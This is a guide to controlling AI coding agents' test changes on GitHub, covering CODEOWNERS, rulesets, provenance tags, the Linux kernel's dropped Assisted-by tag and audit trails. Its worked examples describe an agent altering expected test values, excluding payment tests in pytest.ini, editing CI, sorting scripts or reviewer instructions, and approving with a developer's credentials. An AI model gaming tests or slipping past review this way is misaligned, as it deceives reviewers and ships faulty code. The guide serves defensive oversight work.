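An AI review can now count as one of the required approvals on GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced this as a public preview. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Each Copilot review also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't count as an approval.

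Suppose the shop requires one approval and turns this feature on for every file. Sam's local agent changes 108 to 103, Copilot approves the pull request, and Sam merges it. This satisfies the rule, but nobody except Sam has had to look at the change. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot's review tool can also automatically review pull requests from Copilot's own agent. The documentation doesn't state whether Copilot's approval counts for those pull requests, so a team that enables the feature should check with a harmless one. The team should also exclude tests, and the files that control them, from the paths Copilot may approve.

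By default, GitHub doesn't run CI on a pull request from Copilot until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows", because CI jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. This click lets the checks run but doesn't approve the test change. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators have been able to remove this step since March. Removing it gives the agent faster test results but lets its code run in CI before anyone has looked at it.

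### Files that need the same protection as the tests

An agent can weaken the gate without touching a test, so the team needs to protect these files too:

| File | What a bad edit could do |
|---|---|
| CI workflow | Let a failed test run count as a pass |
| Test configuration or shared fixture | Leave a whole folder of tests out of the run |
| Coverage threshold | Let coverage fall from 80% to 60% without a warning |
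| CODEOWNERS | Remove the pricing team from its own tests |
| Script that sorts changes by risk | Put weakened tests in the lowest tier |
| Instructions for an AI reviewer | Stop it from reporting loosened assertions |

GitHub's *About code owners* recommends keeping CODEOWNERS in the `.github` folder and giving that folder an owner, which also protects the CI workflows there. The same owners can also own the other files.

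Teams can keep some settings outside the repository's files. GitHub lets administrators store coverage limits in a ruleset, as a minimum percentage or a maximum drop from the main branch, though this feature was still in public preview in August 2026. A pull request can't edit a ruleset, but an agent with an administrator's credentials could, so no agent should have them.

### Why checks should run from the main branch

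CI normally runs checks defined in files in the repository. If it uses the proposed change's versions of those files, the agent that wrote the change may also have rewritten the checks on it.

GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the pull request's base branch. If an agent deletes the pricing team's line from the file, that team must still approve any changes to pricing tests in the same pull request. The deletion takes effect only after the merge.

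Copilot code review reads the repository's review instructions from the proposed branch, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. However, an agent that tidies up `AGENTS.md`, a common file of instructions for agents, might delete the instruction to report changed expected values. Copilot's review of that same change would then leave out any expected values the agent had changed.

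An organisation can require a CI workflow from a source repository it names. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* notes that such a workflow ignores filters on branches or file paths, so an agent can't avoid it by changing only certain folders. The organisation can also pin the workflow to a particular branch, tag or commit. GitHub announced this for Enterprise Cloud customers; other teams can make trusted people the owners of the workflow folder.

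A trusted workflow can still run an untrusted script. If the workflow starts the risk-sorting script from the proposed branch, an agent can change the result by editing the script. A safer job works like this:

1. Put the main branch in one folder and the proposed change in another.
2. Run the main branch's sorting script on the differences between them.
3. Run the proposed program and tests with the main branch's test settings and coverage limit.
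4. Compare the number of tests that ran with the number on the main branch.

The jobs that run the proposed code or tests should have no access to passwords or to the credentials that set the approval check. The sorting job only needs to read the diff.

The disadvantage is that a legitimate improvement to CI doesn't take effect until it merges, so a mistake in it may appear only afterwards. A team can run the proposed workflow as an extra check, without letting its result replace that of the required check.

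### A worked example

The online shop has a small repository on GitHub. Its CODEOWNERS file, in the `.github` folder, contains:

```text
/tests/                    @kettle-shop/testers
/tests/pricing/            @kettle-shop/pricing
/tests/payments/           @kettle-shop/payments
conftest.py                @kettle-shop/leads
/pytest.ini                @kettle-shop/leads
/.coveragerc               @kettle-shop/leads
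/scripts/sort_changes.py   @kettle-shop/leads
/AGENTS.md                 @kettle-shop/leads
/.github/                  @kettle-shop/leads
```

GitHub uses the last line that matches a file, so the pricing team owns the pricing tests even though the first line also matches them. The line for `conftest.py`, pytest's usual name for a file of shared fixtures, has to come after the lines for the test folders. If it came first, the pricing team would own any `conftest.py` in its folder instead of the leads.

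The shop has two rulesets for the main branch. The "Always" ruleset has an empty bypass list, and only the leads on call can bypass the "Approval" ruleset.

| Ruleset | Rules |
|---|---|
| Always | Require a pull request and a pass from the `tests` check; block force pushes (which can overwrite the branch's history) and deletion of the branch |
| Approval | Require one approval, including a code owner's where a file has one; cancel approvals when the diff changes; require someone else to approve the latest push; require a pass from the `approval-tier` check |

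GitHub's path rules can't distinguish a new test from a weakened one, so the shop wrote a small app to supply the `approval-tier` check. The app runs the main branch's sorting script and passes a change once the people required for its tier have approved it. It ignores reviews by AI and approvals from the person who instructed the agent. Since the Approval ruleset always requires one approval, every tier requires human review.

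#### The kettle test

Sam asks Copilot to add the loyalty discount. Copilot leaves out the membership check and changes 108 to 103 in the kettle test. A colleague allows CI to run, and the `tests` check passes.

The sorting script puts the change in tier 4, so it needs approval from someone responsible for pricing and from a second person. Sam approves, but his approval doesn't count. Lena, from the pricing team, sees the new figure and requests changes, which blocks the merge.

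Copilot then restores 108, adds the membership check and writes a test for members. The pull request no longer weakens a test, so it falls to tier 3, which requires approval only from someone responsible for pricing. Lena approves the new version, and Sam can merge it.

Under GitHub's default settings, anyone with write access could have dismissed Lena's blocking review. Rulesets can now limit dismissal to named people, teams or apps, according to the newsletter Main Branch, and the shop allows only its leads to dismiss reviews.

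#### A late edit to the help pages

Mia's agent works on her laptop under her account. It redesigns the help pages and regenerates 40 snapshots, which is a tier 3 change. Omar, who is on the testers team and maintains the help pages, approves the change in the morning.

In the afternoon the agent pushes another commit that skips one slow snapshot test. GitHub dismisses Omar's approval because the diff has changed, and `approval-tier` stops passing. Mia can't approve because she is the author. Omar reads the new commit, notices that the skip has no end date and asks for one. If the shop had neither dismissed old approvals nor required someone else to approve the latest push, Mia could have merged the skip using the approval Omar gave before the new commit existed.

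#### One line in the test settings

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make CI faster. The agent adds a line to `pytest.ini` that excludes the payment tests. CI finishes in half the time, the `tests` check passes, and no test file appears in the diff.

CODEOWNERS sends the change to the leads. The script also puts it in tier 3, because it weakens existing checks and affects payments, so someone from the payments team must approve it too. Without the `pytest.ini` line in CODEOWNERS, no lead would need to see the change. If the sorting script also checked only test files, any one developer could approve the change.

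The shop's `tests` check still uses the proposed settings, so it couldn't detect that the payment tests were missing. Running it with the main branch's `pytest.ini` would have kept those tests in the run.

### Emergency merges

Sometimes a team has to merge a repair before the usual approver is awake. The shop lets the on-call lead bypass the Approval ruleset but not the Always ruleset, so even an emergency repair needs a pull request and a passing test run. GitHub (2023) suggested layering rulesets this way for a bot that may skip status checks but still needs a pull request.

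No coding agent should have permission to override the approval rule. GitLab's feature plan *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* proposes letting chosen service accounts bypass approval and recording emergency bypasses for audit. That may suit a program that only updates version numbers, but the rule would no longer restrain a coding agent that used such an account.

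GitHub's push rulesets can reject any commit that changes chosen files, before a pull request exists. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, a contributor can ask to bypass such a rule, and a designated group accepts or refuses the request. This process would suit CI workflows, which rarely need urgent edits, but push rulesets work only for private and internal repositories on the Enterprise Cloud plan.

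An emergency seldom requires changing a test's expected value. If the latest merge broke the shop's checkout, the quickest safe fix is often to revert that merge, which restores the old code and its tests together. If a new fix makes an unrelated test fail, the lead can skip that test until the next working day instead of changing its expected value.

The person who overrides the rule should write in the pull request why the repair couldn't wait, which rules they bypassed and which tests the change affects. They should also open a review task for the person who would normally have approved the change. The team has to set its own deadline for the review. The end of the next working day is reasonable, and nobody should merge further changes to the same tests before then. The reviewer can't be the person who used the override. If the reviewer rejects the test change, the team reverts it even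 if the repair works.

### Common configuration faults

Most faults leave a visible sign, but somebody has to look for it.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Administrators are exempt from the rules | Their pull requests merge without approval |
| The team named code owners but didn't require their approval | GitHub asks the owner for a review, but the merge goes ahead without it |
| A line in CODEOWNERS is invalid, so GitHub skips it | GitHub highlights the error when someone opens the file |
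| An owning team lacks write access | GitHub assigns no owner to the files |
| A broad line follows a specific one | GitHub asks the wrong team for a review |
| A required check accepts results from any source | The merge box names an unexpected author for the result |
| A required check can be skipped | The merged pull request shows "skipped" beside the check |
| Two CI jobs have the same name | Results are ambiguous, and GitHub may block a good change |
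| Branches don't have to be up to date | Tests fail on the main branch after each change passed separately |
| Copilot's approvals count for test files | The only approval on a merged test change is Copilot's |
| GitLab users can edit the approval rule | A merge request has a different rule from its project |

A repository could meet every compulsory rule in a good general standard and still let someone with no knowledge of payments approve a change to a payment test. For example, *Branch protection rules*, a standard from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), requires at least one approval, cancellation of approvals after new commits, and approval of the latest push, but makes code-owner approval optional.

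Some of these faults depend on how two settings interact, so reading the settings page won't reveal them all. An administrator can check by opening a trial pull request that changes one digit in a payment test. GitHub should block the merge before anyone approves, after the requester approves, and after an AI reviewer approves. Once the right people have approved, the administrator can push another small edit and confirm that GitHub blocks the merge again. The trial is worth repeating whenever the team renames a test folder, because the old path in CODEOWNERS will no longer match and GitHub won't report that as an error.

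## Recording which test changes came from an AI system

A provenance record shows which person, agent and model produced a change, and from what instruction. Its first use is in choosing the right reviewers. For example, the shop's `approval-tier` check can ignore Sam's approval of work he asked for only if he is recorded as the person who instructed the agent.

The second use is finding the affected tests when a team discovers a mistake that may have spread. Suppose the shop discovers that its agents were working from an old wiki page, which wrongly gave everyone the £5 loyalty discount. Agents have written or edited 2,000 tests since the summer. If the record contains only the label "AI", someone has to search all 2,000. If it includes the model, and the shop used that model only while the page was wrong, there might be only 600 to search. If it includes the task, and 14 tasks linked to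 the page, the shop can check the tests from those 14 in an afternoon.

The record's third use is to show who is responsible for a change. An agent can't be held accountable for the change from 108 to 103, so the record has to name a person who can.

### Four ways to keep the record

| Record | Finest detail | Effort | What can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the pull request | The whole pull request | One click, or none if a script adds it | Moving to another platform, or reading the history without the platform |
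| Line in the commit message | One commit, with the agent and model | None, once the team has configured the agent to add it | Someone who edits or replaces the message while merging |
| Separate account for the agent | Everything the account submits | Setting up and securing the account | A developer who runs the agent under their own account |
| Line-by-line record | Single lines, with the model and conversation | Installing a tool wherever agents work | Any rewriting of the history that the tool doesn't follow |

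A label on a pull request is enough to send it to the right reviewer, but it doesn't distinguish the agent's tests from those a developer added to the same pull request. People can also forget to add a label, whereas the platform automatically records which account opened the pull request, so a separate account for the agent is more reliable. That account usually identifies the product but not the model, which may change from week to week. The author name in a commit is weaker evidence than the account that opened the pull request, because Git accepts any name the user configures.

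A line in the commit message travels with the code, and anyone can search for it with Git alone. It can also describe the agent's part in the work. In a July 2026 discussion on the Linux kernel's mailing list, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a line that he had taught an agent to add:

```text
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

The last word is the useful one for someone approving test changes, because it shows that the agent wrote tests as well as program code.

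### What an Agent Trace record contains

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for line-by-line records, published by the company behind the Cursor coding tool. It defines what a record contains and leaves each tool to decide where to store it. Here is an invented record for the edit to the kettle test:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7c1f0e52-3b7a-4d0e-9a41-5f2c8e6b1d90",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-12T09:40:00Z",
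  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "3f9c2a7be1d04856a2c7f0b91e6d5c348a7b0f12"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "shop-agent", "version": "3.2" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "tests/pricing/test_discount.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "urn:kettle-shop:conversation:812",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-7" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 12,
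        "content_hash": "murmur3:9b04c7e1"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

Read from the inside out, the record attributes line 12 of the test file, which now expects 103, to an AI model in conversation 812. The other fields are as follows:

| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | The version of the format, a unique number for the record, and the time | Yes |
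| `vcs` | The commit in which the line numbers are correct | No |
| `tool` | The coding tool and its version | No |
| `path` and `ranges` | The file and the lines | Yes |
| `contributor` | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, with the model if there is one | No |
| `url` | Where to find the conversation | No |
| `content_hash` | A short code calculated from the text of the lines, for finding them again if they move | No |

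A record can also link to the prompt and include the tool's own data. To find out who wrote a line, a developer runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line.

The draft's examples give the version as 0.1.0, but its own rules allow only two numbers in a version. More seriously, a record can be valid without a commit, a model or a conversation, and such a record would be useless for tracing a faulty model. The format also has no field for the name of the person who gave the instruction, so a team has to get that from elsewhere.

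The worst gap for test changes is in recording deletions. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but a range refers to lines that exist in the recorded commit, and a deleted test has no lines there. The shop could put the deletion in the extra data, but no other tool would look for it there. A line in the commit message covers every change in the commit, including deletions.

Regenerated snapshots are easier to attribute. When an agent runs a script that writes code, Cursor advises attributing that code to the agent, for instance by comparing the files before and after the script runs. A thousand lines of snapshot that Jest wrote on an agent's command would therefore count as the agent's.

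### What survives squashing, rebasing and copying

Teams often tidy a pull request's history as they merge it. *Squashing* combines several commits into one. *Rebasing* replays commits on top of a newer version of the main branch. Developers also copy single commits to other branches, for example to add a fix to an earlier release. In Git, each of these operations creates a new commit with a new identifier.

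A pull-request label marking a test change as AI-generated survives rebasing and squashing, because the platform stores it with the pull request rather than in the commits. The label doesn't follow a commit copied to another branch. A line in the commit message normally survives rebasing and copying, since Git keeps the message. The line is more likely to be lost in squashing, which combines several messages into one that whoever merges can shorten.

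After a rebase in Git, an Agent Trace record that points to the old commit doesn't match the new one, because the commit's identifier has changed. Cursor notes that Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase. The content hash can help find lines that have moved, but it no longer matches if the text changes, such as when someone renames the variable `total`. It also can't show which of two tests a line came from if both contain `assert total == 108`, because identical lines have the same hash. Cursor writes in the draft only that it expects different tools to try different solutions for rebases and merges.

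*Agent Blame. Track AI-code in your repos* describes Git AI, a free extension to Git that records which lines coding agents wrote. Its makers list 12 agents that report their lines to it. When a developer commits, the extension saves those reports in Git Notes, which Git stores alongside a commit without altering it. The makers claim that the extension rewrites the notes after squashes, rebases, copies and several other operations, so that they are "never lost".

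No one seems to have tested that claim independently. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put Agent Trace in the "Assess" category of its April technology survey and named Git AI, Cline and OpenCode as early signs of adoption. The rating means Thoughtworks thinks the format is worth examining, but the company reports no trial of whether the records last.

Records seem especially likely to be lost in two cases. When someone squashes a pull request with GitHub's merge button, the squash happens on GitHub's servers, where an extension on a developer's laptop can't run. And an ordinary clone or push doesn't transfer Git Notes unless someone has configured Git to include them, so the records reach other machines only if the extension arranges this.

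A team can check both in under an hour:

1. In a trial repository, have an agent add one test and edit another, in two commits.
2. Squash and merge them with the platform's own button.
3. Copy the merged commit to a second branch, and rebase that branch.
4. Clone the repository on a different computer and ask who wrote each line.

If the answer on the second computer is wrong or missing, the line-by-line record can't be the only one.

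### How the Linux kernel adopted a tag and dropped it

The Linux kernel project has made the best-documented attempt to require contributors to declare AI help. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, Nvidia engineer Sasha Levin submitted a patch written entirely by a language model without disclosing it. Reviewers passed the patch, but it slowed the kernel down. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that the reviewers had not checked it properly, partly because it was not labeled as AI-generated.

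Levin later drafted the kernel's policy in a patch called *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*. The patch followed an agreement at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 senior developers. The It's FOSS article *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that he promised to document the rules but did not commit to enforcing them. The rules came out with Linux 7.0 in the first half of 2026.

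Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still forbids AI agents to add that line, because only a person can legally make the certification. It also requires the person who submits the patch to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and it forbids assistants to send anything to the maintainers directly.

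Under the part about disclosure, which lasted only a few months, contributors were asked to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent and model, such as `Claude:claude-3-opus`, followed by any special analysis tools.

#### The July proposals

In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) proposed on 1 July to reduce the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that model names gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no useful information. In an earlier version of the patch, he pointed out that reviewers would still know from the short form to take extra care. Theodore Ts'o, whom Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes in the discussion that followed, added that some developers use unreleased products whose names they can't publish.

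Layton (2026) went further the next day with *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He wrote that not everyone followed the rule and that it wasn't clear what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed. He didn't care about the model's name but wanted to know when someone had used a model, and he wrote in the same thread that the tag was "useful already for many patches in my subsystems".

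Others wanted more detail. One suggestion, quoted by Pinchart (2026), was to record what the model did, from "generate some test cases" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own.

On 22 July Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated Brauner's patch again but hesitated to apply it without a consensus. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before accepting them. A line in a commit message can therefore disappear even when the contributor was honest and nobody squashed the commits.

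#### The October decision

It is unclear whether Corbet ever merged the shorter tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the Maintainers Summit agreed on 8 October to abandon the tag altogether, and that Levin posted a patch the next day to remove it. On 15 October, Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) treated the removal as settled, but a day later Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described it as a proposal. As of 5 November, the kernel's documentation no longer mentions the tag, so the removal has probably taken effect.

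The main reason was that few people used the tag. In the development cycle for Linux 7.3, 1,884 of 18,533 changes carried it, about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed at the summit that about 90% of contributors use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use because they feared a backlash. Corbet said the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it.

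A missing tag had become weak evidence that a change was made without AI help. Suppose that 90% of the changes had AI help, which applies Airlie's guess about people to changes, and that every tag was correct. Then about 16,680 changes had help, including 14,796 of the 16,649 without a tag. A reviewer who saw no tag could lower the estimated chance of AI help only from 90% to 89%.

Laurent Pinchart objected to removing the tag without a replacement. He argued that a rule makes a project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it, and he feared that contributors would now resist when a maintainer asked about AI use. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and attendees at the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set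 of patches. Ryabitsev had argued for this in July 2025, before the tag existed.

Torvalds gave his own example that week in the description of a set of patches, where he wrote that he had directed Claude Code to produce the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text. A reviewer can learn far more from this than from a tag. Because the same assistant wrote the tests and checked the work, a pass is weak evidence that the code is correct.

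Pinchart is right that an unenforced rule can still influence honest contributors. But people can't rely on such a rule to find every test from a faulty model, because most of those tests may have no tag. Brauner's complaint about model names is fair for someone reviewing a patch today, but anyone searching for a faulty model's tests later will need the name.

A company can also configure its agents to write the record and block any merge that lacks it, whereas the kernel had nearly 800 first-time contributors in that one cycle and no control over their computers. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of new pull requests carried the AI label. Its developers had been told to use AI, so they had little reason to hide it and perhaps some reason to exaggerate. Neither figure is a true disclosure rate, because nobody knows how much of the work in either place had AI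 help.

### Missing, wrong and mixed records

Software can check that a record exists and has the right form, but not that it is true. *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag* (Levin, 2026) proposed a check that warned about badly formed tags. It only looked for text on both sides of a colon, so an invented model name and version would have passed. A model may also be wrong about its own version. The software that runs the agent has the name of the model it called, so it should write that name in the record.

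The fear of a backlash among kernel contributors suggests that records may also be missing because developers have a reason not to declare AI help if doing so brings a slower review. A team can remove most of that incentive by asking the same questions about every test change and using the record mainly to identify who requested a change and to search for AI-generated changes later. Reviewers may still treat a labelled change differently, but the rule wouldn't penalize developers for declaring AI help.

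Mixed authorship is normal, and Agent Trace has a "mixed" category for AI output that a person edited and for a person's code that an AI edited. Tests in this category can differ in who chose the expected value. Suppose Sam writes the kettle test and his agent changes one digit of the expected value. Sam wrote almost all of the test, measured by lines or characters, but the agent chose the value it checks for. If the agent instead writes 30 lines of set-up and Sam works out the £108 from the pricing rules, the agent wrote most of the test, but the expected value is sound. A record of test changes should therefore say who or what chose each expected value, because the percentage of AI-written lines doesn't measure this.

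#### Guessing from the code

When there is no record, the style of the code may not reveal whether an agent changed a test. A long test with a comment on every line may well look like an agent's work, but the most dangerous edits are often as short as `assert total == 103`, which contains nothing to distinguish an agent from a person. Nobody appears to have measured how accurately software can identify the author of such an edit. Tang and colleagues found that people often fail to notice AI-written code. Git AI's makers would gain from a way to classify old code, but they say their tool relies on what agents report and does no detection or guessing.

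Even a good detector would misidentify who made some test changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it recognises 90% of agents' test changes and wrongly flags 10% of people's. If agents made 80 of a week's 100 test changes, it would miss 8 of them and wrongly attribute 2 of the other 20 to an agent. A team could use the result as a reason to ask the developer whether an agent made the change, but not to fill in the record.

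Traces such as branch names and configuration files are better evidence of AI authorship than style, but developers can switch them off, so a change without these traces may still have come from an AI system.

### A minimum record for test changes

For most teams, four lines at the end of the merged commit's message are enough. This is a recommendation drawn from the cases above, and nobody has tested it. For the corrected loyalty discount, they might be:

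```text
Requested-by: Sam
Assisted-by: copilot:model-7 [code, tests]
Task: SHOP-412
Expected-values: £103 for members, from the pricing rules
```

The approval check uses the first line to determine whose approval to ignore, and the team can use it later to see whom to ask. The second line lets the team find every test from one model. The third can be used to find the instruction, and a search by task number will usually be narrower than a search by model. The fourth repeats the source of the expected value, which the pull request should already contain.

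The agent's software can fill in the first three lines, so the developer only has to think about the last one. If the agent worked from a file of standing instructions such as `AGENTS.md`, the repository's history already shows what the file contained at the time.

When no AI was involved, the second line should read "Assisted-by: none", and a required check should reject a blank. Thomas Gleixner half-joked at the kernel summit about a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find one handy. The idea is sensible for a company because, if developers may leave the line out, its absence can mean either that nobody used an agent or that somebody forgot to record it. If they must fill it in, the record can be wrong only if someone enters a false answer.

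The lines should go in the pull request's description, where reviewers will see them. GitHub can use that description as the default commit message when it squashes a pull request, which carries the lines into the merged commit. Whoever merges can still delete them, so a second script should check the main branch afterwards and report any commit without them.

Some circumstances justify line-by-line records and a link to the conversation:

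- The tests protect payments, access control or safety, and someone may later need to know why a single expected value changed.
- Several agents or models regularly work on the same pull request, so one line can't show which of them wrote which test.
- Agents start work on a schedule, and no developer remembers giving the instruction.
- A customer or regulator asks for this level of detail.

The conversation is the most valuable part, because it can show whether the agent read the pricing rules or copied £103 from the program's output. It may also contain passwords or customers' details that a developer pasted in, so the team has to decide who can read it before linking to it from every test. Deleted tests still need the four lines, even with the most detailed tool, and the developer should add the names of those tests.

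## Keeping an audit trail of approvals

Suppose an auditor visits the online shop in October 2027 and picks a change from the past year that raised the discount from 10% to 15%. As part of that change, an agent edited the kettle test to expect £102 instead of £108. The auditor asks who approved the edit, which exact version they saw, and what evidence they had. The approver may have left the company, so the shop needs an *audit trail*, a stored record where an outsider can find the answers.

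GitHub calls the pull request the audit log. The pull request is a good place to start because GitHub stores each review with its time and the commit it applied to. But people can edit their comments later, and the pull request only links to the test results, which CI may delete within months. It also does not show which results the approver had when they clicked "Approve".

### The approval record

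These fields answer the auditor's questions:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who accepted the change? | Each approver, the role that qualified them, the time, and any override |
| Which version did they see? | The kind of change, the commit each person approved, and the commit that merged |
| On what evidence? | Check results, the versions of the tools that produced them, and the approver's reason |
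| Whose work was it? | The person who gave the instruction, the agent and model, and the task |

For the kettle test, an invented record might look like this:

```yaml
change:
  pull_request: 1907
  kind: edited assertion, tier 4
  test: test_discount_above_100
  expected_value: 108 -> 102
origin:
  requested_by: Sam
  agent: copilot, model-7
  task: SHOP-431
checks:
  new_tests_on_new_program: 412 passed, 0 failed, 2 skipped
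  old_tests_on_new_program: 411 passed, 1 failed, 2 skipped
  failure: "test_discount_above_100: got 102, expected 108"
  tools: Python 3.14.0, pytest 9.0.1
  not_checked: refunds on discounted orders
approvals:
  - by: Lena (pricing)
    time: 2026-10-19 10:42 UTC
    commit: a81d60c4
    reason: "Pricing rules of 16 October: 15% off above £100"
  - by: Omar (testers)
    time: 2026-10-19 11:05 UTC
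    commit: a81d60c4
    reason: "Only this expected value changed. Same tests run."
merge:
  by: Sam
  time: 2026-10-19 11:20 UTC
  commit: 5be27f19
  override: none
```

A script can fill in everything except the two reasons and the `not_checked` line. That line is based on Sion and April's proposal for a report that marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and lists what the checks left out. They decided against a single trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. An auditor can follow up on a specific gap, such as "refunds on discounted orders", more easily than on a score of "87% confidence".

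The record names Sam as the person who merged the change and Lena as the person who judged the price. If it named only Sam, the auditor would question the wrong person.

### What makes a record trustworthy

The approval has to refer to a *commit hash*, a code that Git calculates from a commit's files, message and history. Changing one digit of one test produces a different hash, so Lena's approval of `a81d60c4` can't cover an edit that the agent pushed that afternoon. (The hashes above are shortened; a real record should hold them in full.)

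The shop squashes its pull requests, so the merged commit has a different hash from the approved one, and the auditor has to compare their diffs. That works only if the approved commit still exists. Once someone has squashed the pull request and deleted its branch, no branch leads to that commit, and a team can easily lose it when moving to another platform. Storing the approved diff with the approval record avoids this problem.

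The approval log should be append-only, meaning that people and programs can add entries but can't change or remove them. The team can make tampering visible by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone changes the approver's reason in entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't alter it.

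Neither the agent nor the approver should be able to write to the log directly. An agent could record an approval that nobody gave, and an approver could improve a weak reason after an incident. A separate service should collect the facts from the platform and add the entry when the change is merged. If a script fills in missing reasons the week before an audit, perhaps a year later, the log won't show what the approver thought at the time.

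The service should also sign each entry with a secret key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the entry is true.

GitHub lets programs submit reviews, so an agent that runs on Lena's laptop with her credentials could approve a pull request in her name. The signed record would accurately show an approval from Lena's account, even though she never saw the change. To prevent this, reviewers should make sure their agents can't access credentials that can approve changes.

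### The SLSA source track

Teams can take some of this from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for showing that nobody has tampered with software on its way to users. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a source track for the writing and review of code. That version was still current in June 2026.

SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

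| Level | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system such as Git |
| 2 | Preserve the history of each branch, with signed evidence of who changed it, when, and under which controls |
| 3 | Have the platform continuously enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on those branches |

From level 2, the platform issues *source provenance* for each new version of the code. This is a kind of *attestation* (a signed, machine-readable statement) that the platform must create at the time of the change. The platform also issues a summary attestation that gives the level a version has reached.

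Level 4 fits the approval of agents' work fairly well. A trusted person must be human, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, two people must approve it, because the agent can't be one of the two. Sam could apparently be one of them, since the text doesn't exclude the person who gave the instruction. The approval must cover the final version, and an approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. If someone copies the £102 test to an older release where the discount is still 10%, that copy needs its own review.

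The specification lets a team exempt a "trusted robot" from review, and gives Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, as an example. It doesn't mention AI agents. A trusted robot must be one that nobody can influence alone, and a coding agent that follows one developer's prompt hardly meets that condition.

Even level 4 shows only that two people agreed to a change, not that they read the test's assertion or knew the kettle's price. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, which don't include the price. A team can add its own claims to the summary, under names that begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`, if the platform enforces them. The shop might use `ORG_SOURCE_TEST_CHANGE_APPROVED`, but an outsider would have to read the shop's documentation to learn what it means.

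A team may claim that a rule has applied continuously only from a stated starting point, and after a lapse it has to restart the claim from a later commit. An override seems to count as a lapse, so if the on-call lead merges an emergency repair without approval, the team's unbroken record of two-person review would end at that commit.

SLSA has gaps that make it hard to rely on alone. It lets each platform choose the format of its source provenance, so GitHub's evidence may look quite different from another host's. Its list of values for the summary also stops at level 3, apparently by oversight, so a summary that follows the list exactly can't record the only level that requires review.

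### Test-result attestations

in-toto, an open-source project, defines a general format for attestations about how people and programs made a piece of software. Xygeni's *Attestation format*, a vendor's guide, explains its layers. The innermost, the *predicate*, holds the claim, such as a test result. The *statement* around it ties the claim to a subject, such as a commit. The *envelope* holds the statement and its signature.

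For test results, in-toto has a predicate with six fields: the overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. The core of a statement about the kettle test could look like this:

```json
"subject": [{ "digest": { "gitCommit": "a81d60c4" } }],
"predicate": {
  "result": "PASSED",
  "configuration": [{ "name": "pytest.ini" }],
  "passedTests": ["test_discount_above_100"],
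  "warnedTests": [],
  "failedTests": []
}
```

The predicate has no separate field for skipped tests. If an agent skips or deletes `test_refund_limit`, the name disappears from the list of passed tests and the result can still be "PASSED". An auditor would notice only by comparing the list with an earlier one. The predicate also has no separate fields for tool versions or the time of the run, so the team has to put those in the configuration or in its own record.

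The program that ran the tests usually signs the statement. GitHub offers a CI step that creates an attestation and signs it with a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a free signing service. The certificate expires long before the audit, so the auditor also needs trustworthy evidence that the attestation was signed while the certificate was valid.

The signature shows that a particular CI job reported these results for this commit. If the agent could edit that job, the signature gives little reason to trust the results. Sion and April similarly argue that the system that starts and configures the builder agent should not also start, configure or stop the verifier agent. The record also needs Lena's reason, because a signed pass can't show that £102 is the right price.

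The in-toto project describes its framework as still under development, and the test-result format is at version 0.1. For now, a small team would probably gain more from a plain record in a protected log than from a full set of attestations.

### What existing rules require

Most teams keep records of approvals because an auditor or regulator asks for them. Three long-standing sets of requirements show how much the demands vary. None mentions AI, and they apply to an agent's test change only because they cover every change of a certain kind.

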